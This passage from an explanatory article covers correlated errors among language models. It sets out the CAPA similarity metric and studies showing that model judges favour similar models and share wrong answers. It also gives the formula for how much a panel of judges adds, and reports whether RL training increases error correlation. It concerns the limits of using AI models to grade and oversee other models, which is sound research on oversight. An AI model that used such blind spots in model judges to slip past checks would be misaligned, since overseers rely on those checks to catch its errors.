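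It then estimates how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If the models give the right option average probabilities of P_1 and P_2, and each question has *m* options,

c_exp = P_1 P_2 + (1 − P_1)(1 − P_2) / (m − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two models give the right option a probability of 70% on average, and each question has four options, *c_exp* is 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from unrelated models.

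Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and after controlling for accuracy it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The researchers compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key accepts mistakes it would also make.

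They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels tended to improve more when the two were less similar. This kind of training would therefore also tend to help less if models became more alike.

The most worrying result is that, across 130 models, more accurate models had higher CAPA scores with models of similar accuracy from other developers. This trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

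CAPA also rises when models become more certain, which complicates the comparison with narrowing. For example, suppose two identical models answer questions with two options, giving the option they favour a probability of 60% and favouring the right one three-quarters of the time. Their CAPA is only 0.03, but it rises to 1 if both become fully certain without changing which options they favour. Some of the trend could therefore reflect sharper predictions rather than more similar preferences. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues report consistent results with alternative measures.

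Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked wrong options at random. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and pairs of accurate models agreed most.

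Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 60%, 20% and 20% of mistaken answers, two unrelated models will agree on 44% of their joint errors. People would probably also agree more often than chance on such questions. Similar training therefore doesn't explain the whole gap above chance, though the shared errors can still do harm.

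Kim and colleagues also used each model's own answers as the answer key for judging other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The understatement matters for overseeing increasingly capable models, since a weaker overseer will mark some correct answers wrong even if the two models share no errors.

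### How much a panel of judges adds

If single judges share errors with the models they grade, developers might use several judges. The value of a panel depends on the average correlation between its members' errors, ρ. For *n* judges, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between judges is 0.2, ten judges provide as much information about an average error rate as 3.6 independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise that equivalent number above 1/ρ, or five.

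*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2 judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%) and far below the 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

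On three datasets, human annotators had effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice those of the models. But the comparison favours people because their majority defines the right answer. If all the models interpret a sentence differently from most people, Kohli counts a shared error, whereas the majority of people are always counted as right.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges, which chose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a standard test for models that score answers. The table shows four panels on the same 400 pairs.

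| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The ten open-weight judges were five models with two prompts each. The strongest models had the most correlated errors, even though they came from three developers. A panel of these models still had the highest majority-vote accuracy, at 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. A high effective number is therefore not enough if many of the judges are weak.

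Wrong labels in the test could explain much of the high correlation. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and three judges make independent errors on 3.3% of pairs. Each judge will appear 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.56, because all three are usually marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. These figures match those in the table. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they report this for the open-weight panel, whose judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels hardly change the correlation. It is unclear how many of the 400 labels are wrong, so the result for the strongest models needs checking by hand.

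Correlations between forecasting errors also come partly from the events being forecast. If an event with a 20% chance happens, every forecaster who correctly said 20% has the same large error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. A fair comparison would need people to forecast the same events.

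### Does training make models share errors?

Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reinforcement learning increases shared errors. They compared three open-weight models before and after GRPO training, with two prompts per model. The average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, which is evidence against the idea that such training always makes models' errors more alike.

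However, the three models had already gone through instruction tuning, so most of their narrowing may have happened before the experiment. The new training also raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.3% to 62.0%. Goel and colleagues' stronger trend among instruction-tuned models suggests the opposite, but it comes from released models that differ in many other ways. Neither result shows how a model's diversity and the errors it shares with other models change together across training stages.
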